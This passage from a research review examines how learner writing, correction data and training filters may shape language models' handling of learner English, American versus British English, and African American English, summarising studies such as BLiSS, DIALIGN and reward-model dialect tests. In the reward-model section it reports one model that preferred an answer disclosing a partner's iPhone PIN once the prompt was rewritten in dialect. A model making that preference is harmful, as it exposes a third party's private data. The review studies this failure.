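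These results suggest that filters keep polished grammar lessons and drop raw learner writing. This is an inference, since no published audit appears to have tested it on learner text. Nayeem and Rafiei's audit, for instance, counts American and British forms. The part about lessons is plausible because a clear explanation of when to use "the" has the format and purpose that recent filters select for.

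The main evidence for the claim about learner writing comes from a study of African American Language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove text in that variety than mainstream American text. Texts that their classifier labelled as African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The drop may partly reflect topic, because many of the texts are song lyrics or social media posts. Learner English is also a different variety, so filters may treat it differently. The TOEFL result counts against the claim, because it suggests that a learner's topic matters more than their errors.

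Researchers could settle the matter fairly easily by running each filter on the Write & Improve essays and on their corrected versions. The two versions of each essay have the same topic and almost the same length, so any difference in score would come from the corrections.

If the inference is right, the correction text that reaches a model over-represents the errors that teachers like to write about and contains relatively few of the odder ones that appear only when learners write freely. A model might then reliably mark "discuss about" as wrong but be inconsistent about a phrase that no lesson mentions.

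### Correction pairs that developers add on purpose

Some developers add learner text deliberately instead of relying on what a web crawl collects. In *CSRP*, Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) set out to build a system that corrects Chinese. They gave an existing model further pretraining on 5.9 million samples, of which about 1.18 million came from Lang-8 and a collection based on the HSK, a Chinese exam for foreigners. The other 4.72 million were general text, included to keep the model from losing its other abilities. They trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction.

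Correction data thus made up 20% of the samples, more than a thousand times the share that the public Lang-8 pairs would have in C4. Its share of tokens was probably lower, since a corrected sentence is usually shorter than an encyclopedia article. Tian and colleagues added the data because they think general models learn mainly from standard text and know too little about learners' errors. They did not measure the pretraining data to check this, but the small shares above fit their claim.

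Grammar correction also suits instruction tuning, because a learner's sentence and its correction already have the form of a request and an answer. The makers of the leading assistants do not publish their instruction-tuning data, so the number of correction tasks in it is unknown. Conversations with users could be another source, since people often ask chatbots to correct their English. A model, not a teacher or volunteer, wrote the corrections in those conversations.

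*A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2021) kept the learners' sentences from Lang-8 but replaced the volunteers' corrections with new ones written by a large model. Smaller models trained on the new pairs did better on two standard tests than models trained on the original pairs. Systems trained on this version of Lang-8 still learn from real learners' errors, but their standard of what is correct comes from another model.

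## What happens when models are trained on learner text or on corrections

Several experiments come close to comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without correction text. Some researchers trained models only on learners' essays, or trained an existing model further on them. One group included errors and their corrections in a model's pretraining data, but the subject was mathematics. Another measured how little text it takes to change a model's grammar.

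### Three versions of one sentence

Gao and colleagues built the BLiSS collection to test whether models treat learners' real errors differently from errors that learners are unlikely to make. Each item has three sentences: one that is correct, one with a single learner error, and one with an error of the same type in a different place.

A program made the triplets from 2.8 million learner sentences and their corrections. It discarded pairs that differed only in spelling, punctuation or capital letters. When a sentence had several errors, the program made a separate item for each and corrected the others in that item. Then it created the artificial error. If the learner had left out an article, for example, the program left out a different one. After automatic checks, 136,867 triplets remained. The researchers reviewed 100 of them by hand and found that more than 95% were accurate.

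In the item about playing sports, the program moved the surplus "the" two words to the left. The table uses invented numbers for this item, starting from a corrected sentence of 11 tokens and 33 bits. In the learner's sentence, "the" adds 2 bits and raises the surprisal of "sports" by 4 bits. In the artificial sentence, "the" adds 4 bits and raises the surprisal of "we" by 9 bits.

| Version | Ending | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token |
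|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | when we play sports. | 11 | 33 | 3.00 |
| Learner | when we play the sports. | 12 | 39 | 3.25 |
| Artificial | when the we play sports. | 12 | 46 | 3.83 |

The most demanding measure, strict order, is the share of items for which

$$\mathrm{BPT}(\text{corrected}) < \mathrm{BPT}(\text{learner}) < \mathrm{BPT}(\text{artificial})$$

The model in the table passes. Three sentences have six possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random would pass about 17% of the time. Gao and colleagues also report how often a model ranks the learner's sentence above the corrected one, and how often it ranks the real error above the artificial one. They hope to see what they call selective tolerance, where a model ranks correct English highest but ranks a typical learner error above a contrived one.

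Averaging over tokens can favor a learner's sentence that has an extra article. If "the" made "sports" only half a bit more surprising, the learner's sentence would have 35.5 bits over 12 tokens, or 2.96 bits per token. The model would then count as preferring the learner's sentence, even though it gives the corrected sentence a higher total probability. Missing articles have the opposite effect, because leaving out an easily predicted word raises the average. BLiSS has more missing determiners than surplus ones (19% of items against 11.5%), so the scoring probably doesn't inflate the overall preference for learners' sentences by much.

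### Models trained only on learners' essays

Gao and colleagues trained nine models from scratch on learners' essays, four on EFCAMDAT and five on the Cambridge Learner Corpus. All nine used the architecture of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tested these models only on the 17,380 triplets from Write & Improve, a corpus none of the nine had been trained on. The other models learned from general text or transcribed speech.

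The last column of the table gives scores on BLiMP, a standard test of 67 grammatical patterns. Each item has two nearly identical sentences, and the model gets it right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

| Models | Training text | Preferred learner's sentence to corrected one | Preferred real error to artificial one | Strict order | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 large bilingual models | General text in two languages | 13–16% | 61–68% | 35–58% | 81–82% |
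| 4 small bilingual models | Speech to children, in English and another language | 14–29% | 60% | 35–44% | 66% |
| 2 B-GPT models | Spanish and English, mixed or one after the other | 12–13% | 66% | 55% | 53–54% |
| 4 SLABERT models | Speech to children in another language, then adults' English | 57–63% | 46–52% | 14–17% | 48–52% |
| 4 EFCAMDAT models | Learners' essays | 40–70% | 48–62% | 11–24% | 50–55% |
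| 5 Cambridge models | Learners' essays | 30–46% | 52–62% | 18–30% | 53–55% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

The 35% for strict order among the large bilingual models looks doubtful. It belongs to a Japanese–English model whose other scores imply at least 44%, unless the model rated many learner and corrected sentences exactly equal.

The EFCAMDAT models differ sharply from the large bilingual models. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on learner text may have made models accept learner-like forms indiscriminately. However, most of the EFCAMDAT models' scores are also close to chance, and a model that has learned very little English will often prefer the learner's sentence because it can't tell it from the correct one.

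Results from the SLABERT models support this reading. These models preferred learners' sentences in 57% to 63% of cases, more often than three of the four EFCAMDAT models did, even though they weren't trained on learner essays. Their developers pretrained them on another language, then froze most of each model and let only its representations of individual words adapt to English. A model with poor English, whatever the cause, can apparently show a high preference for learners' sentences.

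Other comparisons suggest that the essays did matter. The small bilingual models were trained on only 10 million words of English, less than a quarter of what the cleaned EFCAMDAT contains, yet they preferred the learner's sentence in at most 29% of cases. A shortage of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The B-GPT models did no better on BLiMP than most of the EFCAMDAT models but preferred learners' sentences in only 12% to 13% of cases, so a poor BLiMP score doesn't always come with a preference for learner errors.

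The training settings may also have played a part, as the essay models may have needed more training. Gao and colleagues went through EFCAMDAT five times with a learning rate of 0.00005, a setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the model. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a smaller GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of ordinary web text, going through it 20 times with a learning rate 12 times as high. Their model scored 75% on BLiMP.

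The results by level also count against the idea that models picked up learners' errors. Beginners make more errors than advanced learners, so a model trained on beginners' essays should prefer learners' sentences most often. Judging by their names, the five Cambridge models differ in the level of the essays they were trained on. The model for A1, the lowest level, preferred the learner's sentence in 35% of cases, while the C1 model did so in 46%. The C1 model may have had less text to learn from, but Gao and colleagues do not give the amount for each level.

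The paper does not define the names of the four EFCAMDAT models, LM-EF, Noise-EF, Contr-EF and Compl-EF. "LM" presumably means ordinary language modelling, and "Contr" might mean a contrastive method, which trains a model to separate two kinds of example. The missing definitions matter because Contr-EF preferred the learner's sentence in 70% of cases, compared with 40% to 42% for the other three.

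Contr-EF also preferred real errors to artificial ones in 62% of cases, about as often as the large bilingual models did. It seems to have learned something about where learners make errors, while the other three were close to guessing. Its strict-order score was only 24%, but a model that prefers the learner's sentence 70% of the time can get the full order right in at most 30% of cases. Contr-EF is therefore the best candidate for a model that learned learner English, but it's unclear what training produced it.

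### Adding learner essays to an existing model

A model trained only on learners' essays has no other English for comparison. Continued pretraining avoids this problem by training an existing model further on new text. Researchers first used it on learner corpora to build "artificial learners", models that predict what a student would write. Wonbin Kim, for example, trained a model on essays by Asian learners to study how those learners use "at", "for", "in" and "on".

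For *Evaluating the Generalisation of an Artificial Learner* (2024), Stearns, Ballier and colleagues started from BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. They trained one copy further on 723,282 learner texts from EFCAMDAT. They trained another on C4200M, a set of sentences into which a program had put errors, with about the same mix of error types as in learner writing. They then took 977 texts by French undergraduates, hid each word in turn, and checked whether the models could guess it.

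The original BERT's top prediction was correct 60.0% of the time. The copy trained on real learner essays from EFCAMDAT reached 64.8%, while the copy trained on artificial errors fell to 58.6%. A realistic mix of error types was evidently not enough to imitate learners. The improvement from real essays may come as much from learners' topics and simple vocabulary as from their errors. Most words in a learner's essay are correct, and Stearns and colleagues did not score the incorrect ones separately.

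Their results for prepositions are more suggestive. The original BERT gave its first guess an average probability of 71%, but only 55% of those guesses were right. In the EFCAMDAT copy, training on learner text lowered that average to 64%, and 58% of the first guesses were right. The original model was overconfident about prepositions, perhaps partly because it predicted standard usage where a learner had written something else.

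The EFCAMDAT copy's predictions differed most from the original's in beginners' texts, and the difference shrank steadily at higher levels. A model would show this pattern if it used learner English when a text looked like a learner's and ordinary English elsewhere. Stearns and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. EFCAMDAT contains few advanced essays, so training on it may have done little to change the model's predictions for advanced texts.

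Nguyen then tested whether continued pretraining on EFCAMDAT helps models score exam essays. Nguyen further trained copies of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on the corpus. Nguyen then trained the copies and, for comparison, the originals to predict examiners' scores on the FCE and on IELTS essays.

The typical error fell in only two of the six combinations of model and exam. BERT's error fell from 2.32 points to 2.10 on the FCE, which has a 20-point scale, but rose from 0.63 to 0.74 on IELTS, which has a 9-point scale. RoBERTa's error rose on both exams, and on IELTS it went from 0.71 to 0.85.

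Nguyen suspected that the training texts were at the wrong level. EFCAMDAT consists mostly of beginners' texts, while the vocabulary of the FCE essays was closest to levels B1 and B2 and that of the IELTS essays to C1. Nguyen therefore trained new copies on one range of levels each: A1–A2, B1–B2 or B2–C1. BERT's error on the FCE was lowest after training on B1–B2, at 2.06 points. On IELTS, B2–C1 gave the best result of the three ranges, but the original BERT was still better.

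Nguyen reports that essays from a particular range of levels beat the full corpus in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each comparison tested three ranges against the full corpus. If all four were equally good, at least one range would beat the full corpus by chance in about 18 of the 24.

The quantity of learner text may matter more than its level. Each proficiency range had 8 million tokens, about an eighth of the whole corpus. RoBERTa's error on IELTS was 0.72 after training on beginners' essays alone, compared with 0.71 before training and 0.85 after training on the full corpus. Since more than half of the full corpus comes from levels A1 and A2, the low level of those essays can hardly be the main reason for the increase in error. But Nguyen trained each model only once, and the IELTS test set had only about 107 essays, so differences of this size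 could be partly chance.

Scoring accuracy is only indirect evidence of what a model treats as correct English. Nguyen notes that general pretraining may supply the knowledge of conventional English that makes learner writing stand out. If further training on learner text makes learners' errors less surprising to the model, that writing could stand out less. This would explain why more learner text sometimes made scoring worse, but Nguyen did not measure surprisal.

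### Errors followed by corrections

The maths experiment by Ye and colleagues, which trained models on solutions containing wrong steps that were then retracted, is the closest parallel to correction pages in pretraining, although it contains no learner English.

The gain in accuracy over models trained on perfect solutions depended on how often the training data included false starts. When the program inserted one with a probability of 5% at each step, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose by six points if the question came after the problem description, but by only half a point if it came first. At a probability of 50%, the gain was about 16 points in both cases. Even 5% is far more than the share of correction text in any web corpus.

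The models learned to make errors when the data contained enough of them. After training with an error probability of 50%, they took back an average of two to four steps per problem. Ye and colleagues could reduce this by masking, which leaves the wrong steps out of the training objective so that the model learns to continue after an error without learning to produce it. Masking made little difference to accuracy, and when the data contained fewer false starts, the models rarely reproduced errors even without it.

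The reason is that the errors are spread over many different wrong steps. Ye and colleagues give an example in which a solution can continue with two correct steps or eight wrong ones. If half of the training examples go wrong at this point, and the errors are evenly divided, each wrong step has a probability of about 6% and each correct one 25%, so a model that picks the most likely step will still pick a correct one. The researchers also cite work on artificial grammars, in which a model trained only on sentences with mistakes could still produce correct ones when it kept to its more likely choices.

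Errors in learner English are less varied. After "We need to discuss", a learner who makes an error will usually write "about". Suppose that 60% of learners at some level write "discuss about the problem" and the rest write "discuss the problem". In essays at that level, "about" is then the most likely next word, so restricting a model to the most likely words will not prevent the error. The model could still write "discuss the problem" in a business letter, where the error is rare.

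Success also means something different in the two tasks. In the maths experiment, a model could start a wrong step, withdraw it and still get full marks. An assistant that drafts an email has to avoid the error in the first place, because the finished email shouldn't contain a correction like "when we play the sports, sorry, play sports". When it edits someone else's writing, it has to find an error it did not make. Ye and colleagues did not test either ability in English.

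Because real errors are hard to collect, the researchers also tried making fake ones. They inserted a random later step from a correct solution and then withdrew it. This worked nearly as well as using properly designed errors, although some of the withdrawn steps were not wrong. If the same is true of English, a volunteer who overcorrects by replacing acceptable wording would teach a model to make corrections about as well as one who fixes real errors.

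### How small a share can matter

Correction text is such a small part of web corpora that it could affect models only if they can learn from very little. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether they can learn grammar this way. Their GPT-2 model did worse than chance on nine of BLiMP's 67 patterns. For each of the nine, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with documents written by a larger model. The documents imitated news reports, recipes, legal texts and many other genres, and used the target pattern without drawing attention to it. Only about 3,000 sentences in the million added tokens contained the pattern.

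Accuracy improved on eight of the nine patterns. The table shows four of them, with made-up examples, and the average for all nine. The model has to rate each example as more likely than an ungrammatical rearrangement or variant of it.

| Example of the pattern | No added text | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the player that the coach trusts has ever scored. | 21% | 42% | 31% | 69% |
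| It's herself that Maria blamed. | 37% | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Maria has read which book? | 45% | 49% | 53% | 63% |
| The woman who thanked the boys blamed herself. | 49% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| Average of all nine patterns | 35% | 42% | 44% | 57% |

The improvement came from the content of the new sentences, not simply from adding machine-written text. When Renduchintala and Bhatia added 1% synthetic documents that did not target any pattern, the average score was 32%. Training on more ordinary text does not always work as well as adding targeted documents. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a far larger model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 50% on the pattern in "It's herself that Maria blamed", while the small model trained with the targeted documents scored 79%.

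The smallest dose, about 30 sentences or 0.01% of the text, had the largest effect on that pattern, raising accuracy from 37% to 72%. Models that received documents for other patterns scored between 28% and 51% on it, so the rise to 72% is unlikely to be chance. The same dose raised accuracy on "only" and "ever" from 21% to 42%, but this improvement is less convincing because accuracy also reached 45% in a model whose extra documents targeted an unrelated pattern.

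That smallest dose is close to the 0.016% that the public Lang-8 pairs would make up in C4. But the comparison overstates the influence of correction text. Volunteers correct hundreds of different things, while Renduchintala and Bhatia devoted all the added documents to one pattern. They also trained on the text 20 times, so 30 sentences became 600 exposures. The Lang-8 pairs' share of FineWeb would be about a hundred times smaller than their share of C4.

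A little extra text also helps most where ordinary text offers hardly any evidence, as with rare sentences like "It's herself that Maria blamed". Millions of people write "play sports", so a few thousand corrections of "play the sports" would add little to what a model had already learned, unless the format of a correction teaches something that ordinary sentences cannot.

The added documents contained only correct sentences, with no comments on grammar, so their effect supports the explanation based on ordinary text at least as much as the one based on correction text. A correction page could change a model's grammar in the same way, just because the volunteer's version is another example of good English.

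### Why raw and corrected text may have opposite effects

The experiments suggest that learner writing without corrections should make a model more tolerant of learners' errors. Training on "play the sports" makes that phrase more likely, and the copy of BERT trained on EFCAMDAT became better at predicting learners' writing. Raw learner text therefore poorly explains why some models correct too much, and if learner writing has made models stricter, the corrections must be responsible.

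The evidence that corrections have this effect is weaker, because it combines a maths experiment with a study of correct sentences. The size of the effect could also depend on how a page is processed before training. Suppose a diary entry contains "play the sports" and a volunteer corrects it in the comments. If the software that extracts text from web pages keeps the entry but drops the comments, the model trains on the error without the correction. Filters that remove repeated text could have a similar effect on a larger scale by removing entries with a corrected copy and keeping those that nobody corrected.

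EFCAMDAT contains both learners' sentences and their corrections, so researchers could use it to directly compare a model trained on the original essays, one trained on the corrected essays, and one trained on each original followed by its correction. Neither Stearns and colleagues nor Nguyen did this. Gao and colleagues may have used the corrections in one of the variants they left undefined.

Even that experiment would not settle what happens in a large assistant. A model trained only on learner essays learns their English as the norm, and continued pretraining gives the essays extra influence because they come last. In web pretraining, learner text is scattered among much more writing of other kinds, so a large model has far more chance to learn which kinds of page contain which kinds of English.

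## Why models favour one variety of English

Many requests to a model don't indicate which variety of English the user wants. A model that explains how rainbows form has to write either "color" or "colour", and it will usually write "color".

A model's default to American English is easy to confuse with two other behaviours. A model may give worse answers to questions in African American English, or lower scores to text written in it. It may also treat a form as wrong, for example by telling a Nigerian writer to remove "about" from "discuss about the problem". Corrected learner writing is an unlikely cause of the American default, because few tutors mark "colour" as a mistake. It is a much more likely cause of models rejecting "discuss about", which tutors correct all the time.

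### How American the training data are

To measure the default, Nayeem and Rafiei collected 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British words. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling ("traveler" and "traveller") and 275 are different words ("elevator" and "lift"). For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of occurrences in a corpus, and then averaged the shares.

Single words miss differences of grammar and phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". To include these, the researchers built a score called DIALIGN. The program splits a text into all its overlapping runs of two to five words. It drops runs that contain names, which depend on the topic more than the variety, and runs that consist only of very common words like "of the". It then looks up the average frequency of each remaining run *g* in American and British books from 1950 to 2022, using data from Google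 Books, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(g) = \log_2 \frac{f_{\mathrm{Am}}(g)}{f_{\mathrm{Br}}(g)}$$

A positive value points to American English and a negative one to British. Runs that are almost equally common in both are weak evidence, so the program multiplies each value by a weight:

$$w(g) = \frac{|f_{\mathrm{Am}}(g) - f_{\mathrm{Br}}(g)|}{f_{\mathrm{Am}}(g) + f_{\mathrm{Br}}(g)}$$

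The weight is 1.5 times as large if the run contains a word from the list of pairs. Finally, the program adds up the American and British evidence separately. The text's American score is the American total divided by the sum of the two totals, and a text that scores above one half counts as American.

Suppose that only two runs in a short text survive the filtering. One contains "elevator" and is eight times as common in American books as in British ones. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 3 and the run's weight is 7/9 × 1.5, which gives 3.5 points for American English. The other is "at the weekend", which is, say, four times as common in British books. Its logarithm is −2 and its weight is 3/5, which gives 1.2 points for British English. The American score is 3.5/(3.5 + 1.2), or 74%.

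DIALIGN correctly identified the variety of English in 93% of 1,500 short news passages, half from the BBC's England pages and half from HuffPost's US news. The two outlets also differ in style and subject, which may have made the task easier.

All six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined were mostly in American English. The last column gives the share of documents that DIALIGN classified as American in a sample of 10,000 from each corpus.

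| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Documents classified as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 (web) | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web) | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

The word counts are rough. "Organize" is counted as American, although Oxford University Press uses it too, and "flat" is counted as British even when an American is writing about a flat tire. The first error inflates the American count and the second inflates the British one, but the American lead is too large and too consistent to result from these errors.

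Developers could use post-training to restore some balance, but the public datasets for it are also mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of the words they tracked in 21 of these datasets, and 76% of the occurrences were American. The share was 81% in data for preference judgments, reward models and safety, and reached 87% in one dataset of safety preferences.

The 76% pools all occurrences, which gives common words more influence, so it is not directly comparable with the table. When the researchers averaged the shares pair by pair, as they had for the pretraining corpora, the post-training data were 89% American in spelling and 76% in vocabulary. Both figures are higher than those for any of the six pretraining corpora.

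One possible reason is that developers fill these datasets with answers from earlier models, which already wrote American English. WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which a language model wrote, has the highest share of American English, at 90%. Databricks Dolly, which the company's employees wrote, has the lowest, at 65%. But OpenOrca has a share of only 72%, even though it also consists largely of machine-written answers.

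### From the data to the model's own English

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, builds its vocabulary based on how often strings of characters appear in a sample of text, so it tends to split common words into fewer pieces. All nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested needed 13% to 19% more tokens for British vocabulary than for American, and eight needed 3% to 5% more for British spellings. Developers sometimes reuse each other's tokenizers, which can spread the imbalance. StableLM 2, a model from a British company, divides every word in the study the same way as OpenAI's GPT-4.

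The researchers then tested whether models assign higher probability to American spellings than to British ones. They put both spellings of a word into the same plain sentence, such as "The word is colour", and compared the average surprisal per token. They kept only pairs with equal token counts, so length could not explain the difference. The table shows how much higher the surprisal was for the British version, in nats per token. A nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

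| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.30 | 0.42 |

In all ten models, the British spelling was more surprising than the American one in every pair. This consistency is unexpected, because the full list includes "dialog" and "dialogue", and many Americans write "dialogue". The test used only "core-quality" spelling pairs, which may have excluded such cases.

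The gaps in the base models are roughly what frequency alone would produce. The test sentences have about five to eight tokens, so Llama's gap of 0.19 nats per token adds up to 0.9 to 1.5 nats per sentence, which makes the American version 2.6 to 4.5 times as likely. In C4, American spellings have a 75% share, a ratio of 3 to 1. Falcon3's larger gap implies a higher ratio, but 75% is an average, and some pairs are far more one-sided. Nayeem and Rafiei did not compare each pair's gap with that pair's own frequencies, which would be a much better test.

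The gap was larger after post-training in all five families. The even more American post-training data would explain this, and so would raters who preferred American spelling. Post-training may also make a model assign more probability to its likeliest words generally, which would widen the gap between any common form and a rarer alternative, whichever variety the common form belongs to. Nayeem and Rafiei accept that their comparison can't identify the cause, because each developer changed many things at once.

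They asked ten models 600 questions, half from Google searches and half from a Reddit forum, and requested 50-word answers. They removed questions that contained any word on their list. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current. When the prompt asked simply for English, DIALIGN classified 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American.

Even when the seven larger models were asked for British English, DIALIGN classified 42% to 51% of their answers to the search questions as American, and 30% to 42% of their answers to the Reddit questions. For three small models, the share barely changed, at 63% to 70%.

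DIALIGN has to assign every answer to one side, and a 50-word answer may contain no stronger evidence than a phrase that is slightly more common in American books. The 45% of GPT-4o's British answers that it classified as American therefore need not all contain spellings like "color". The study also has no answers by British people to the same questions for comparison. If DIALIGN classified a third of those as American too, the larger models would have followed the instruction quite well.

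The frequency of American English in training data can explain on its own why models default to it. Corrected learner writing might even work slightly against this default, because several of the largest collections come from Cambridge, where examiners presumably accept British spellings such as "colour".

### What happens with African American English

Schools, publishers and governments support British English, while many people wrongly regard African American English as careless standard English. If models treat African American English worse than its rarity would explain, rarity cannot be the only cause.

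Elle compared texts with the same meaning in African American and standard American English to find the source of this disadvantage. One set paired tweets with standard rewrites, and another contained reasoning problems in both varieties. Models were 3.1 percentage points less accurate on the African American versions of the reasoning problems than on the standard ones. Random typing errors and translation into other languages each lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

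Tokenizers might explain the difference in accuracy, since they divide African American English into more pieces. To test this, Elle made nine models read the problems one character at a time, so that both versions were divided in the same way. If the tokenizer had caused the difference, the difference should have shrunk. It grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall. This rules out a simple effect of how the tokenizer divides the question. The tokenizer could still have had an effect during pretraining, because the models had learned from text divided into the usual pieces.

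Results for other varieties also count against the tokenizer explanation. Elle found that texts in Indian and Singapore English took fewer tokens than the standard originals, possibly because the rules used to generate them leave out small words. Yet *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that Singapore English caused the largest drop in performance of the varieties tested, and attributes this to how far its grammar differs from standard American English.

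Elle also examined what models would learn from each version by comparing gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change a model's internal numbers, so texts that teach similar things should have similar gradients. Elle measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects scored 0.35 on average, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard English problem gave a score of 0.36, about the same as changing the dialect.

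Elle takes this as a sign that dialectal text is harder for models to learn from. A more modest reading is that a gradient mostly reflects a text's wording, because models are trained to predict the next token. Two unrelated maths problems in standard English share much of their wording. The nine models' surprisal was also higher on the African American versions, by 0.56 nats per token on average. We would expect both results if the models had simply seen much less of the dialect, so neither shows that anything in training marked it as wrong. Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of a model's development, but the study trained no models and so could not identify when in training it begins.

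The same caution applies to a stronger claim in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), which cites the lower accuracy on African American English as evidence that models treat non-standard varieties as deviant or inferior. A model may process a variety less accurately without rating it as inferior. To show that it does, we need cases where the model has to judge the language, and reward models provide some.

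### Reward models that seem to disagree

Elle gave ten reward models the same correct answers to reasoning problems and varied only the dialect of the problem, using standard or African American English. A model that scored only the content of an answer would give it the same score both times. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, answers scored higher after the standard version for algorithm problems (by 0.43 points) and higher after the African American version for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14), with no significant difference for maths.

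*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 17 reward models, found a much more consistent bias. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used automated rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. After the conversion, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave the PIN.

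The researchers also kept the prompt in African American English and compared the scores of the standard and converted versions of the answer. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. An assistant trained with these scores would learn to reply in standard English to people who write in African American English.

The two studies differ in which text they varied, and this probably matters most. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, training fits the score *r* to the probability that people prefer *y*₁:

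$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects the probabilities, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt leaves them unchanged. This kind of training therefore doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Elle compared the scores of one answer after two different prompts, so the changes of direction may be largely arbitrary. Mire and colleagues compared two answers to one prompt, which is the comparison reward models learn to make and the one that matters when developers use them to train an assistant.

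The way the researchers obtained their dialect texts may also have affected the results. Mire and colleagues repeated one of their tests, without a prompt, on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Perhaps the models had penalised the converted answers because they were unnatural. African American readers had rated the rules for spelling out pronunciation only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Alternatively, a reward model may penalise a dialect in a chatbot's answer but not in a tweet.

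Converted text does not always exaggerate a bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a study in which models' reasoning suffered considerably less when rules added dialect features than when people rewrote the text. The rules may insert a few features and leave the rest of a question easy to follow, but the same features could look like mistakes in an otherwise formal answer.

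People can prefer answers in standard English without feeling contempt for the dialect. Mire and colleagues mention research in which African American speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Raters may expect a machine to sound neutral, and they regard the standard variety as neutral.

### Dialect features that look like learner errors

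Correction text could affect African American English without ever mentioning it. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists among the dialect's features leaving out "be", as in "She tall", and leaving off the third-person *-s*, as in "He eat". Learners of English also write these forms, and tutors correct them. A model that learned from thousands of such corrections could easily apply them to anyone who writes "He eat", including speakers of the dialect, because the corrections do not depend on who the writer is.

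The same list also includes features that learners would rarely produce, such as "be" for repeated events ("They be waking up too early") and "done" for completed ones ("I told him you done changed"). If correction text contributes to the bias, models should penalise "He eat" more heavily than "you done changed", after adjusting for how often each occurs. If the bias comes from unfamiliarity or stigma, the overlap with learner errors shouldn't matter.

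World Englishes overlap with learner English even more, and some corrected corpora may already treat features of these varieties as errors. For example, some of the Singapore students who wrote the NUCLE essays presumably grew up with Singapore English, in which a sentence like "The soup very hot" is ordinary in conversation. A system trained on corrected essays will tend to mark the missing "is" as an error in any text. The corrections are fairly clearly the cause in such systems, because their training consists of corrections, but it is still a guess that they have the same effect on a general assistant.

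For *A Corpus-Based Morphosyntactic Analysis of Grammarly-Corrected Philippine English Tweets* (2026), researchers ran Grammarly, a commercial tool, on 160 tweets from eight cities on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The tool often inserted prepositions and articles, removed other prepositions, and standardised spelling. The researchers judged many of its corrections to be false positives that treated regular features of Philippine English as mistakes.

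However, their abstract reports neither a rate nor a comparison with tweets from elsewhere. People everywhere leave out small words on Twitter, so Grammarly might have inserted just as many articles into tweets from Ohio. To separate the effect of informality from that of Philippine English, researchers would need equally informal tweets from both places, and a Philippine reader to decide which corrections were necessary.

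A model may get a variety of English wrong even when asked for it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 had to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the local features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a different language, whereas a Nigerian academic would write an abstract in something close to British English. The model had apparently learned the conspicuous features of Nigerian English but not how Nigerians write formal prose.

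### Testing frequency against prescription

To find out whether models have learned a prescriptive judgment, we need forms that tutors often correct but some World Englishes accept, such as "discuss about". We can then test whether models disfavour these forms more than their frequency in the training data predicts.

Let *S* be the surprisal, in bits, of a whole sentence, and let *n* be the number of times a form occurs in the pretraining data. For a disputed form *f* and its standard counterpart *s*, the excess penalty is

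$$E(f) = \big[S(f) - S(s)\big] - \log_2 \frac{n(s)}{n(f)}$$

The part in square brackets is how much less likely the disputed form is under the model. The last part is how much less likely it would be if only frequency mattered. An excess of zero means the model matches the data.

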